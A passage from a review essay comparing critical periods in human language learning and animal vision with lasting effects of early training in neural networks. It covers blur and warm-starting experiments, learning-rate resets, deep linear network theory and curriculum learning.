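A different analysis gave less support for a single sharp age. In *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) fitted the original data separately for each type of learner. A smooth decline suited monolinguals, bilinguals and people who moved to an English-speaking country early. A sudden change fitted better only for those who moved later, at 19.0 years, and those who learned English elsewhere, at 18.6 years. They think these breaks could reflect the end of schooling. Tenenbaum has also raised a social explanation, telling MIT News that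 people leave home or start full-time work at about that age. A larger sample cannot settle whether the cause is social or biological, because growing up changes what people hear and do as well as how their brains work.

### Missing a first language, or losing one

Deaf children whose parents do not sign may have no accessible language for years. *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* (Cormier, Schembri and colleagues, 2012) tested how accurately deaf adults could judge whether sentences in British Sign Language were grammatical. Accuracy fell with the age at which people had learned the language, up to about age eight, but not beyond. Those who learned it after that age seem to have already had English as a first language, and may have used it to learn signing.

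Mayberry and Kluender (2017), in *Rethinking the critical period for language*, argue from research on American Sign Language that learning a first language late is different from, and much more serious than, learning a second language late. In an earlier experiment, Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) compared deaf adults who had all learned English at school. Those who had signed from infancy did about as well on English grammar as hearing people who had learned English as a second language, while those with little language in early childhood did far worse.

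People who lacked an early first language are the worst late learners, which counts against a simple version of entrenchment. If learning a first language ended the critical period, they should learn best. Early language seems to build something that later languages use, as French did for Romanian in Choi and colleagues' translation networks. A network trained first on English resembles a person learning a second language late, so it shouldn't be compared to people severely harmed by missing a first language.

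Adopted children can show the reverse and lose their first language. Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Brain Imaging of Language Plasticity in Adopted Adults*, tested eight adults who were born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees could not pick out Korean sentences among other foreign languages, and brain scans showed no special response to Korean. All eight spoke fluent French, so their early years of Korean had not prevented a second language from replacing it.

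The loss of a first language may be less complete than it looks. In *Mapping the Unconscious Maintenance of a Lost First Language*, Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of girls whom French-speaking families had adopted from China, usually at about age one. The girls understood no Chinese, but their brains responded to its tones as Chinese speakers' brains do.

### Maturation or entrenchment?

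The adoptees fit fairly well with the experiential account, in which entrenchment closes the window, because they stopped hearing Korean and it no longer competed with French. But they were also young enough to fall within the window that Hartshorne and colleagues estimate, so they are also consistent with an innate timetable.

Hartshorne and colleagues reject gradual interference from the first language as the cause of the decline, because interference should build up throughout childhood, but their estimate of learning ability stays level until the late teens. They also found only small differences in final English scores between speakers of different language families. In *Linguistic dissimilarity increases age-related decline in adult language learning*, Schepens, van Hout and van der Slik (2022) found a clearer effect in 56,024 adult immigrants learning Dutch. The decline with age was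 larger for people whose first language was less similar to Dutch. A timetable alone would not predict this difference, but a timetable combined with the benefit of knowing a similar language could produce it.

Neither account alone fits all of this evidence. In the visual cortex, where experiments are possible, the critical period eventually ends even if the animal sees nothing, but it ends later than usual. A mixture of the two accounts would therefore not be surprising in language.

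Newport (1990), in *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning*, proposed instead that children learn language better than adults because their abilities are limited, an idea often called "less is more". On this view, children can hold only a little in memory, so they take in small pieces of language, which makes it easier to work out how the pieces combine. Adults take in whole phrases and have more possible patterns to sort through.

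Elman (1993) tested a similar idea in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks*. He trained a small recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when simple sentences came first and complex ones gradually replaced them. It also succeeded on the full range if Elman wiped its memory every few words at first and then less and less often.

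Rohde and Plaut (1999) could not reproduce the advantage in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*. Their networks learned the complex sentences without training on simple ones first. When they made the sentences more realistic by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting with simple sentences made the final result worse. They suspected that Elman's networks had failed because their initial weights were too small for learning to begin. "Starting small" is therefore weak support for restricting early data, and it concerns the complexity of the sentences, not their quantity.

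### What a network would have to show

A network that ends up worse after a bad start shares only one feature with the kittens. For the comparison to hold in more detail, it would also have to pass the tests for persistence, timing and self-closure, which correspond to the kittens' failure to recover, the immunity of adult cats and the longer window after rearing in the dark. Achille and colleagues' work on blurred images is the closest test of timing so far. The animal experiments suggest two further signatures:

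- **A deadline for repair.** Switching to the missing data soon after the deficit begins restores performance, and the same switch later does not.
- **Competition.** A first stage of English harms a later language more than an equally long first stage of noise.

If language has a critical period, a second language added late should also end up worse than one present from the start, even with equal exposure and enough time to converge. Researchers can test this directly by adding a second language late in a language model's training, which avoids differences in schooling or motivation between learners.

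Pawlak almost closed the gap in image networks by resetting the learning rate. Such a repair would not necessarily rule out the comparison with animals, because breaking down perineuronal nets also restores plasticity in an adult animal whose critical period has ended. The practical difference is that a developer can reset a learning rate with almost no effort.

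## Experiments that degrade an image network's early data

Researchers can easily repeat the kitten experiment on an image network, varying the length and timing of the deficit while keeping everything else the same. Most of this research builds on Achille and colleagues' finding that early blur does lasting damage. Later experiments suggest that the damage depends heavily on the learning rate when training switches to clean images.

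### Blurring the first epochs

Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across an image. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For the first t epochs, they shrank every picture from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail much as a cataract would. They then trained on the original pictures for 160 epochs.

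When the blur lasted longer than 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was much less accurate than one that had only seen clean images. In the worst cases it made three times as many errors.

To find out when blur does the most harm, the team also applied it for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The harm peaked when the blur began around epoch 30, midway through the phase when accuracy normally climbs fastest. Blur that began much later did little or no harm. Kittens' vulnerability to visual deprivation follows a similar curve.

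In these runs, however, the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch. By epoch 100 it was below 5% of its starting value, so blur applied that late could hardly change the weights. The sliding-window results therefore show when blur matters under this schedule, which may itself cause part of the decline.

The effect also appeared in a ResNet (a design with shortcut connections between layers), in a network without convolutions that classified handwritten digits, and when training used a different optimiser. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. Stronger weight decay made the window longer and less sharp, which Achille and colleagues attribute partly to slower learning.

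### Which deficits leave a mark

Turning the images upside down for the first epochs did no lasting harm, and neither did shuffling the labels so that, for example, every cat counted as a truck. The networks quickly caught up once training switched to normal images and labels. An upside-down photograph has the same edges and textures as an upright one, so the filters the network learns from it remain useful. Shuffled labels mainly affect the last layer.

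Blur removes the fine detail that the early layers would normally learn to detect. When the blur lasted too long, the filters in the first layer stayed smooth even after training on clean images. *Lost but not erased* takes the contrast between blurring and flipping as evidence that early learning becomes entrenched mainly in a network's low-level representations.

Replacing the images with random noise was less harmful than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the classes. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network falsely learns from blurred images that pictures have no fine structure, but learns nothing about pictures from noise. This fits the idea that learning ends the critical period, and it parallels the milder effects of rearing an animal in the dark.

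Pawlak tested a wider range of deficits. At moderate severity, changes in brightness or colour saturation did no measurable harm, fog and motion blur lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and pixelation and glass-like distortion lowered it more. The ranking depended on severity. Among random noise, pixelation and blur, noise did the most harm at a moderate level, after 140 epochs, but the least at the highest level.

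Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, ran a closer equivalent of the experiment on a kitten with one eye closed. They fed the left and right halves of each image into separate pathways that joined further up, and at first blurred only the right half. They then trained the network on clean images for another 180 epochs. If the blurring had lasted long enough, competition between the two pathways left the units in the last layer responding only to the left half, even after the training on clean images. Accuracy fell less dramatically and is a poor measure of this change, because the network could often recognise the object from the left half alone.

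### Fisher information

To explain why the window closes, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which describes how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. If a tiny change in a weight alters the predictions a lot, that weight has high Fisher information. If the weight can change freely without much effect, it has little. The total over all weights is

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

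Here x is an image, y is a label drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights. The total is the squared length of this gradient, averaged over many images and labels.

This number rose quickly in the early epochs, then fell while accuracy continued to improve slightly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as reorganisation, in which the network discards unnecessary connections.

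They also measured how much information each layer held. In a network trained normally, the middle layers held most of it. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, the top layers held most of it, and training on clean images no longer changed this. When the blur ended earlier, the information partly moved back to the middle layers. Flipping the images instead of blurring them hardly affected the distribution.

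The total Fisher information of an undamaged network rises and falls at about the same time as the sensitivity to blur. The method does not guarantee this match, because the sensitivity is measured from the final accuracy of other networks, which were trained with a deficit. But both curves have a single early peak, and the team fitted one to the other with a formula that has three adjustable constants, so many other quantities that surge during rapid learning might fit about as well. To show that high Fisher information causes the sensitivity, researchers would have to change it directly and check that the sensitive period moves.

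High Fisher information is not harmful in itself. Networks with a blur deficit had more of it than normal networks and performed worse, but in a study of regularisation two years later, the networks with the highest peak Fisher information performed best.

### Regularisation that matters only early

*Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) treats the absence of regularisation as a kind of deficit. The two regularisers are weight decay and data augmentation, which here means randomly cropping and mirroring the training images.

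In runs of 200 epochs, switching off either regulariser after about epoch 100 cost no accuracy. Starting weight decay at epoch 50 instead of at the beginning raised the error from about 5% to 7%, although the network then had weight decay for most of its training. Applying it for only 50 epochs gave the clearest result:

| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
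| 0–50 | 1.92 |
| 25–75 | 1.39 |
| 50–100 | 0.24 |

The late networks' weights kept moving after the change, but to solutions that were no better, so the networks were not simply stuck. The declining learning rate is a more serious alternative explanation, because it multiplies the weight-decay term in every update and so made late weight decay weaker. The pattern was similar when the rate stayed constant for 60 epochs at a time, which makes it less likely that a smooth decline in the rate explains everything.

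Timing mattered much less for data augmentation than for weight decay. In the main tests, a 50-epoch window of augmentation had about the same effect whenever it was applied. This result is more relevant to designing data mixtures, because augmentation changes the data while weight decay changes the update rule. It gives little reason to think that variety in the data must come early.

In these experiments, final accuracy correlated more strongly with peak Fisher information (0.92) than with its value at the end of training (0.29). Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that the blur experiments showed the opposite pattern, and suggest that both too little and too much Fisher information may be harmful.

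### Warm-starting

Early training can hurt a network's later performance even when the images are undamaged. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on half of CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and then on the full dataset for another 350. They compared this warm-started network with one trained on the full dataset from random weights. Both learned to classify the training images perfectly, but the warm-started network scored lower on new images, at 74.4% against 78.0% with the Adam optimiser. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, it scored 35.0% against 41.4%.

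The first half was a random sample of the same images, so it contained nothing misleading. Even a few epochs of training on it did some harm. Logistic regression, a simpler model whose loss has a single minimum, was hardly affected.

Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, found the same gap with four optimisers, all at constant learning rates. Adding the data in more stages made the final result worse. Wider and deeper networks still had a significant gap, whereas extra capacity solved the problem in Harwani and Zheng's random-label experiments.

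Phasing in the new images gradually did not remove the gap either. However, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that gradual change makes loss of plasticity less of a problem.

### Resetting the learning rate

Pawlak repeated the blur experiment with a ResNet whose learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch, and the damage appeared again. When he reset the rate to 0.1 as he switched to clean images, the gap almost disappeared. In a warm-starting version, where the network first trained on only 1,000 images, the reset removed the gap completely.

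In the original comparison, every network trained on the same number of clean images, but at different learning rates. The table shows the rates in Achille and colleagues' main experiment, assuming the learning-rate schedule kept running while the images were blurred.

| Blur ends after | Learning rate when clean images arrive | Share of starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs (control) | 0.050 | 100% |
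| 40 epochs | 0.015 | 30% |
| 60 epochs | 0.008 | 16% |
| 100 epochs | 0.0024 | 5% |
| 140 epochs | 0.0007 | 1% |

A network that trained on blurred images for 100 epochs then had to learn fine detail at a twentieth of the control's learning rate. Pawlak's reset gives it roughly the same training on clean images as the control, but from different starting weights. The gap then nearly closes, so later training seems able to repair most of the harm done by the blurred images themselves.

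Achille and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the experiment at a constant learning rate. They found a similar effect over a longer period and concluded that the decaying rate could not be the explanation. But the constant rate was 0.001, one fiftieth of the starting rate in the main experiment, and the decaying schedule takes about 128 epochs to get that low. Their test therefore shows that the damage can last without a falling rate, but not whether it requires a low one.

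Pawlak's results suggest that it does. The higher the rate after the reset, the better the network recovered, and restarting at 0.001 made the gap wider than leaving the schedule unchanged. Berariu and colleagues likewise found that a tenfold higher rate in the second stage greatly reduced the warm-starting gap. Golatkar and colleagues tried a constant rate of 0.001 in their regularisation experiments and called the results inconclusive, because the test error was almost twice as high as with their usual schedules.

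The learning rate therefore accounts for most of the evidence. A network with a low rate has trouble replacing what it learned from blurred images, whether the rate fell to that level or started there. A useful test would keep the rate high through both the blurred and the clean stages and lower it only at the end. In the terms used for animals, the blur experiments show something closer to a sensitive period than a critical one.

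The learning rate determines how much a network can relearn after a deficit, but it does not explain why some deficits are worse than others. Blur, noise and flipping all came before the same kind of clean training, yet only blur did severe damage. The content of the early data seems to determine how much the network has to relearn.

Resetting the learning rate can also have less effect than expected, because an update of the same size changes the network less as its weights grow during training. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) use an effective learning rate, which for ordinary gradient descent is the learning rate divided by the squared length of the weight vector. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 and then on the full dataset. Raising the rate again while keeping the weights from growing gave the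 same final accuracy for all three starting amounts. Raising it without controlling the weights was less effective. Weight growth might explain the small gap that remained after Pawlak's reset, though he did not test this.

A high learning rate can also erase what a network learned from its early data. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and some warm-started networks matched those trained from random weights. But these networks had in effect started again, since they took just as long to train and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights.

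Ash and Adams got better results by multiplying every weight by a number below 1 and adding a little noise before each new round of training. With new images arriving 1,000 at a time and a multiplier of 0.6, this "shrink and perturb" method matched the accuracy of training from scratch in much less time. Choi and colleagues' results also suggest that a reset need not erase everything a network has learned. Their translation networks learned Romanian better after training on French, even though the team reset the learning rate.

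### Damage that average accuracy hides

Pawlak also degraded the early images of only some classes. The resulting networks often mistook objects from the other classes for members of the degraded ones. When half the classes had degraded early images, the networks confused the two halves in both directions, but rarely confused the classes whose images were never degraded with each other. Overall accuracy can remain high despite these errors, so the problem is easy to miss.

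He concludes that resetting the learning rate is less effective against this kind of damage. The paper's confusion matrices compare networks with and without a deficit, but not with and without a reset, so it is unclear how much less effective the reset is. The experiment is still a useful warning for multilingual training, where some languages have a normal start and others don't.

Testing only on clean images can also miss benefits. Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, argue that early blur helps by pushing a network to rely on overall shape. Their ResNet trained on strongly blurred images for 13 epochs, mostly on mildly blurred ones for 27, and then mostly on clean ones for 160. Its error on clean images rose from 5.2% to 6.9%, but its error on images with noise, snow and other corruptions fell from 25.0% to 18.8%.

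Early blur may deserve little of the credit, because about a fifth of the images in the last stage were still blurred. When Raj and colleagues simply blurred 20% of the images throughout training, they got nearly the same result:

| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Blur first, then mostly clean images | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| 20% blurred images throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |

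The scores for the blur-first schedule differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate set of runs. The mixture did a little better on clean images and the blur-first schedule did a little better on corrupted ones, so the order mattered much less than whether the network saw blurred images at all.

### Locating the end of the period

If early training matters most, it is useful to know when that phase ends. In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) looked for the point after which a compute-heavy training method is no longer worth the extra computation. They began training with three randomly altered copies of every image, then switched to one. They tried switching at every epoch of a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, and switching at epoch 24 already gave nearly the same final accuracy as using three copies throughout.

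Their method estimates this point from a single run:

1. After each epoch, measure the angle between the current weights and the initial ones, expressed as a cosine distance.
2. Plot the distance against the epoch, with both axes scaled to run from 0 to 1.
3. Fit a straight line to each window of five epochs.
4. End the expensive phase when the slope falls below 45 degrees.

On these axes, a 45-degree slope means the weights are turning away from their starting direction at their average speed for the whole run. The method therefore finds the point where they begin to turn more slowly than average, which was also epoch 24. In tests with a larger network on five datasets, it cut training time by 49% to 66%. Accuracy rose on two datasets and fell on three, with the largest drop, 2.4 percentage points, on CIFAR-100.

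Fukase and colleagues call this the end of a critical period, but they did not test whether early harm was reversible. They found the point at which extra copies of the images are no longer worth the extra training. Ordinary augmentation continued in every run, so the result is compatible with Golatkar and colleagues' finding that augmentation can help at any time. The 45-degree threshold came from initial experiments on image classifiers, and a developer would have to recheck it before using it to decide when to add a new language to a language model's training.

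### From repeated images to text seen once

The network in the blur experiment had seen each image about 30 times when it was most sensitive to blur. A large language model sees most of its English text once, so "epoch 30" has no direct equivalent in its training. The number of updates is not a good guide either, because the sensitive window depends on depth, weight decay and the learning rate.

The warm-starting gap is tied especially to repetition. Those networks fitted their training images perfectly and differed only on new ones. A model that reads fresh English text throughout its first stage has little chance to memorise it, so this harm should be smaller. The risk is greater for a model that starts with a small dataset and repeats it. In Pawlak's experiments, starting with 2% of the images did more damage than any of the image corruptions. If that carries over to text, it favours starting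 with the high-resource data.

Ash and Adams also trained networks on one image dataset and then on another. The earlier training often helped when the second dataset was small, but starting from random weights was frequently better once that dataset was large enough. Choi and colleagues' results are similar in that Romanian benefited and Chinese did not, although French did no visible harm to Chinese.

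The harm from an early deficit also depends on the training objective. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on pairs of frames from videos. For part of the training they paired frames from unrelated videos, so that the network couldn't learn to use motion. When the network was trained to name the action, an early deficit lowered final accuracy by up to 20%. When it first learned to fill in missing parts of the frames and then learned to name actions, early deficits did much less harm. Language models also learn by predicting missing content, so they may be less vulnerable than image classifiers, though the evidence is a single experiment with one kind of deficit.

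None of this guarantees that a language model stays plastic. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained small models, with 5 to 27 million parameters, on an unchanging mixture of eight languages, without degrading the early data. The models still became slower at learning a new language.

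## Mathematical models of early training

The experiments with blurred images do not explain why early damage sometimes lasts. In a real image network, possible causes include a falling learning rate and units that get stuck and stop learning. Some researchers therefore study networks simple enough to describe with a few equations, where they can remove these causes and see whether a critical period still appears.

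### Deep linear networks

In an ordinary network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A deep linear network leaves out the nonlinear step. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently because the effect of changing one layer depends on the weights in all the others.

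Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how these networks learn. The data consists of independent features, each a pattern that links certain inputs to certain outputs. A feature's strength, S, measures how strongly the data shows the link. If the network has two layers of equal scale and has learned an amount k of the feature so far, then

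dk/dt = 2k(S − k)

where the unit of time depends on the learning rate. The term S − k is the error that remains. Learning is slow while k is small, speeds up, and stops when k reaches S. Strong features come first. Starting from k = 0.01, the network has learned half of a feature of strength 10 by time 0.35, but needs until time 2.3 to learn half of a feature of strength 1.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) uses deep linear networks because they have no units that can freeze, and it keeps the learning rate constant. Frozen units and a decaying learning rate therefore can't explain any lasting effects of early deprivation in these networks.

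### Two pathways and one feature

Kleinman and colleagues' model of a pair of eyes builds on *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022). The input passes through two separate stacks of layers, pathways a and b, and the network adds their outputs. Either pathway can learn any feature, and learning stops when their contributions k_a and k_b add up to S. To imitate a closed eye, they stop updating the weights of pathway b for a while. Pathway b's existing output still counts toward the sum, so pathway a only has to learn the rest.

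The following numbers are an illustration based on their equations, not a result from the paper. If each pathway has two layers of equal scale, then

dk_a/dt = 2k_a(S − k_a − k_b)

dk_b/dt = 2k_b(S − k_a − k_b)

Both pathways respond to the same remaining error, and each grows in proportion to what it has already learned. The ratio k_a/k_b therefore stays constant while both are learning.

Suppose S = 10 and both pathways start at 0.01. Without interference, each ends at 5. If pathway b is instead blocked until a reaches 1, when the network has learned only a tenth of the feature, the ratio of a to b is 100 to 1. The ratio stays there when b starts learning again, so the final split is about 9.90 to 0.10. Pathway b never catches up, however long training continues, because a soon removes the error that b would have learned from.

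Depth makes this more extreme. With D layers of equal scale, each pathway follows

dk/dt = D × k^(2 − 2/D) × (S − k_a − k_b)

With four layers, k_a^(−1/2) − k_b^(−1/2) stays constant. It equals 1 − 10 = −9 when the block ends. For the two contributions to add up to 10, k_b must end near 0.012, barely above where it started.

| Layers per pathway | Constant while both learn | Final k_a | Final k_b |
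|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k_a − k_b | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | k_a / k_b | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | k_a^(−1/3) − k_b^(−1/3) | 9.99 | 0.014 |
| 4 | k_a^(−1/2) − k_b^(−1/2) | 9.99 | 0.012 |

A single-layer pathway learns at the same speed however little it has learned so far, so a late start puts it at little disadvantage. In deeper pathways, even a small random advantage grows. If a starts at 0.011 and b at 0.009, without any block, the final split is 5.5 to 4.5 with two layers but about 9.4 to 0.6 with four. Shi and colleagues found that one pathway also tends to dominate in simulations of both linear and nonlinear networks. In infinitely wide networks, random differences between the pathways vanish and they share each feature evenly.

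The timing of the block matters too. Blocking b after both pathways have reached 5 changes nothing, because no error is left to learn from. In this model, then, learning itself ends the critical period, rather than a fixed schedule. Blocking b when both are at 2.5, and keeping it blocked until a finishes learning, gives a split of 7.5 to 2.5. Blocking both pathways at the start only postpones learning, which fits the finding that a kitten's cortex changes less with both eyes closed than with one.

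But the network gives the right output in all of these cases. The block changes which pathway holds the feature, and that would affect performance only if the network later had to rely on pathway b alone, as a kitten does when someone covers its good eye.

### One window per feature

Kleinman and colleagues checked the equations by training networks with four layers per pathway on a task with eight features. They blocked pathway b for 150 epochs, starting at epoch 0, 400 or 750. After the earliest block, pathway a represented all eight features. By epoch 400, the pathways had learned the four strongest features equally, and the block shifted only the four weakest to pathway a. The latest block had almost no effect. Each feature therefore has its own window during which a block can affect it, and the windows for the weakest features stay open longest. Networks using either of two common nonlinear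 functions behaved similarly, although with one of the functions the middle block also slightly affected features the network had partly learned.

In another test, they blocked pathway b for the first 200 epochs and permanently prevented pathway a from learning the second-strongest feature. Pathway b later learned only that feature. This matches a 1972 animal experiment in which a deprived eye could take over only the part of the visual field where the open eye had a lesion. A pathway that starts late can therefore still learn what the earlier one has not.

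### A large learning rate can undo the result

Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods depend mainly on depth and the data, not on details of the optimisation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that at least one such detail, the learning rate, can matter a great deal.

The equations above assume infinitely small steps. With real steps, training can't settle at a solution where the loss curves too sharply, because each update overshoots. For one feature and pathways of D layers, the sharpness at a solution is

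D × (k_a^(2 − 2/D) + k_b^(2 − 2/D))

and training is unstable when this exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. With four layers and S = 10, the sharpness is about 126 if one pathway holds the whole feature and about 89 if they share it equally. At a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100. The one-sided solution is then unstable and the even split is stable.

Training at such a rate has two phases. In the first, one pathway pulls ahead as before. In the second, the weights overshoot back and forth, so the error doesn't settle at zero. These oscillations gradually move part of the feature to the weaker pathway, until the solution is flat enough for training to settle. If the rate is much higher, the stronger pathway may overshoot so far that its contribution changes sign, which stops the rebalancing. This mechanism doesn't work with only two layers, because every split of the feature between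 the pathways is then equally sharp.

Kim and Lee studied imbalances caused by the starting weights or by differences in depth, rather than by blocking a pathway. Their result still suggests how a high learning rate could repair early damage, as it did when Pawlak reset the rate after training on blurred images. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small nonlinear network.

The optimiser probably matters too. Language models usually train with methods such as Adam, which rescale the updates so that weights with small gradients move almost as fast as those with large ones. In the extreme case where every weight moves by the same amount per step, the block in the example above would give a split of about 7.0 to 3.0 with two layers, or 8.8 to 1.2 with four. The late pathway still ends up with the smaller share, but the gap is much narrower than in the original example.

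### How a first task can damage a second

Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion to study damage to the output itself. The network must reconstruct a 100 × 100 table of numbers from a sample of its entries, usually 2,000 of the 10,000. This is possible because the table combines only a few underlying patterns, the number of which is called its rank. The network represents the table as a product of D weight matrices.

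A deep network that starts from small weights tends to find a simple solution, because strong patterns grow first and weak ones barely grow. A three-layer network reconstructed a rank-5 table from its visible entries almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0001. A one-layer network had an error of 0.795, because fitting the visible entries doesn't change its predictions for the missing ones.

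The researchers then trained networks on a rank-10 table for varying lengths of time before giving them 30,000 epochs on the rank-5 table. A short first stage did no harm, but networks that trained long enough to learn many of the ten patterns kept too many patterns in the second stage and filled in the missing entries less accurately. The harm, relative to networks that had started with the rank-5 table, was greater in deeper networks. Starting with a rank-2 table or another rank-5 table did no harm, so the effect depends on how the tasks are related as well as on the length of the first stage.

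The damage also depended on how many entries of the final table were visible to the network, and it disappeared with 3,000 or 4,000. The number of free parameters in each table may explain why. A 100 × 100 table of rank 10 has 1,900, and one of rank 5 has 975. A network that still has ten patterns can therefore fit 2,000 visible entries almost regardless of their values, which leaves no error to drive the removal of the extra patterns. It can't fit 3,000 entries without finding something close to the real solution.

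Damage can occur even when the first stage contains nothing misleading. Some networks began with 1,000 entries of the final table and then received the rest. When the full set had only 1,250 or 1,500 entries, a longer first stage worsened reconstruction. This closely resembles the warm-starting gap in Ash and Adams's image networks.

The same tendency to keep early features can be an advantage. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, consider a task in which only s of d possible inputs matter. The first stage has already identified all but m of them, with the right signs and no mistakes. Without noise, the second stage then needs a number of examples that grows like

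s + m log d

If 100 of 10,000 inputs matter, the formula gives about 1,020 when the network has found none of them in advance and 190 when it has found 90. The formula omits constants, so only the comparison is meaningful. The network needs less data because it no longer has to search for the inputs it knows about, even if it hasn't learned their exact weights.

If the first stage has also selected irrelevant inputs, however, they can remain in the final solution, because gradient descent implicitly penalizes adding a new input but not keeping an inherited one. Declèves and colleagues show that, with noisy data, training can find the missing inputs and correct wrong signs before it adds new irrelevant inputs, provided there is enough data and training stops in time.

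Some networks hardly depend on the first stage. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show that the scale of the starting weights affects whether a network reuses its early features and whether it can keep refining them. In their theory, reuse trades off against refinement, but a network can do some of both if its earlier layers start with relatively small weights. This combination works best when the second task needs only some of the features from the first. They found that the same settings affected generalisation in image networks and in small transformers trained on arithmetic.

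### Easy examples first

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, use a different model to ask whether the order of examples changes how fast a network learns or how well it finally performs. A "teacher" network labels each example using only half of the example's inputs. A one-layer "student" network has to learn the teacher's rule, including which inputs to ignore. The irrelevant inputs are all zero in easy examples and vary as much as the relevant ones in hard examples.

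The student sees each example once, with the easy ones first, the hard ones first, or in random order. It learned faster with the easy ones first and, with the best settings for each order, never did worse than with random order, though final accuracy improved only modestly. Hard-first training was best in some cases with little data, and also when the starting weights were too large. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that this dependence on settings might explain why earlier studies disagreed about the best order.

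If the student instead repeats each stage's data until it stops improving, the early stage has no effect on the result. Its loss has only one minimum, so the student ends at the minimum for the last stage's data wherever it starts from. To give the first stage a lasting influence, the researchers add a penalty to the second stage's loss:

(γ/2) × ‖W₂ − W₁‖²

Here W₁ is the set of weights at the end of the first stage, W₂ the current set, and γ the strength of the pull back towards W₁. With this penalty, easy-first training did noticeably better than training on all the data at once when few of the inputs were relevant. When more than half were relevant, splitting the data into stages could make performance worse.

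This helps to explain why the effects of early training persist in Kleinman and colleagues' deep networks but not here. Those effects can be permanent only if the later data allows more than one solution, or if something ties the weights to their earlier values.

Extra capacity can also make order matter less. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer network that needs at least four hidden units to recognise four clusters of points. With exactly four, a poor start can leave a cluster without a unit, and training on easy examples first makes this less likely at moderate noise levels. With many more units, every cluster is likely to get one anyway, so starting with easy examples no longer helps. In tests on two image datasets, the benefit also declined in larger networks. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest that such curricula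 may still help some very large language models because those models remain small relative to the difficulty of their task.

### What carries over to language models

The mathematical models show that early training can have a lasting effect without a decaying learning rate or ageing hardware. Language models differ from them in several ways, so these results don't establish how large the effect is in a language model.

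In the two-pathway model, the window closes because the error disappears. A language model rarely converges fully, and one trained on English still makes large errors when it first sees Gaelic. Competition should therefore do little to stop it learning what its English features don't cover, just as the blocked pathway could still learn the feature the other pathway lacked. The matrix-completion result is more worrying for a scarce language. If the model can fit a small amount of Gaelic by adjusting features that suit English, training may do little to replace them with better ones.

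Choi and colleagues reset the learning rate in every staged run, but Kleinman and colleagues did not do so in any of their experiments. Kim and Lee's work gives some reason to think that a high rate would weaken the influence of early features, although a language model trained on small random batches behaves less predictably than their networks.

The two-pathway model also differs in capacity from Harwani and Zheng's narrow image networks. Each pathway can represent every feature, so the two compete only to reduce the remaining error. The image networks probably had too little capacity when they reused the same units for two tasks. The two-pathway model doesn't cover that case, and a language model trained on trillions of tokens may have no surplus capacity.

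Linearity is probably the hardest limitation to assess. In the solvable version of these networks, the data fixes the features in advance, and each feature develops separately except for competition between pathways. In a language model, later features build on earlier ones, which could make early mistakes harder to correct or early learning more useful. The nonlinear networks that Kleinman and colleagues tested are too small to show which effect is more common.

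The models predict that a first stage, whether harmful or useful, has the most effect when later data is scarce. Choi and colleagues found that French helped Romanian but not Chinese, as one would expect if the features learned from French were mostly the right ones for Romanian.

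## Experiments that delay a model's second language

Researchers can test how much early training matters in a language model by training it on one language, adding a second late, and comparing it with a model that learned both from the start. Constantinescu and colleagues made this comparison to test theories about how people learn languages. People who start a second language late usually end up weaker in it, and adults rarely lose their first language after they stop hearing it. The models, however, did not end up weaker in a second language added late, and they forgot their first language after training on it stopped.

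### Five ways to schedule two languages

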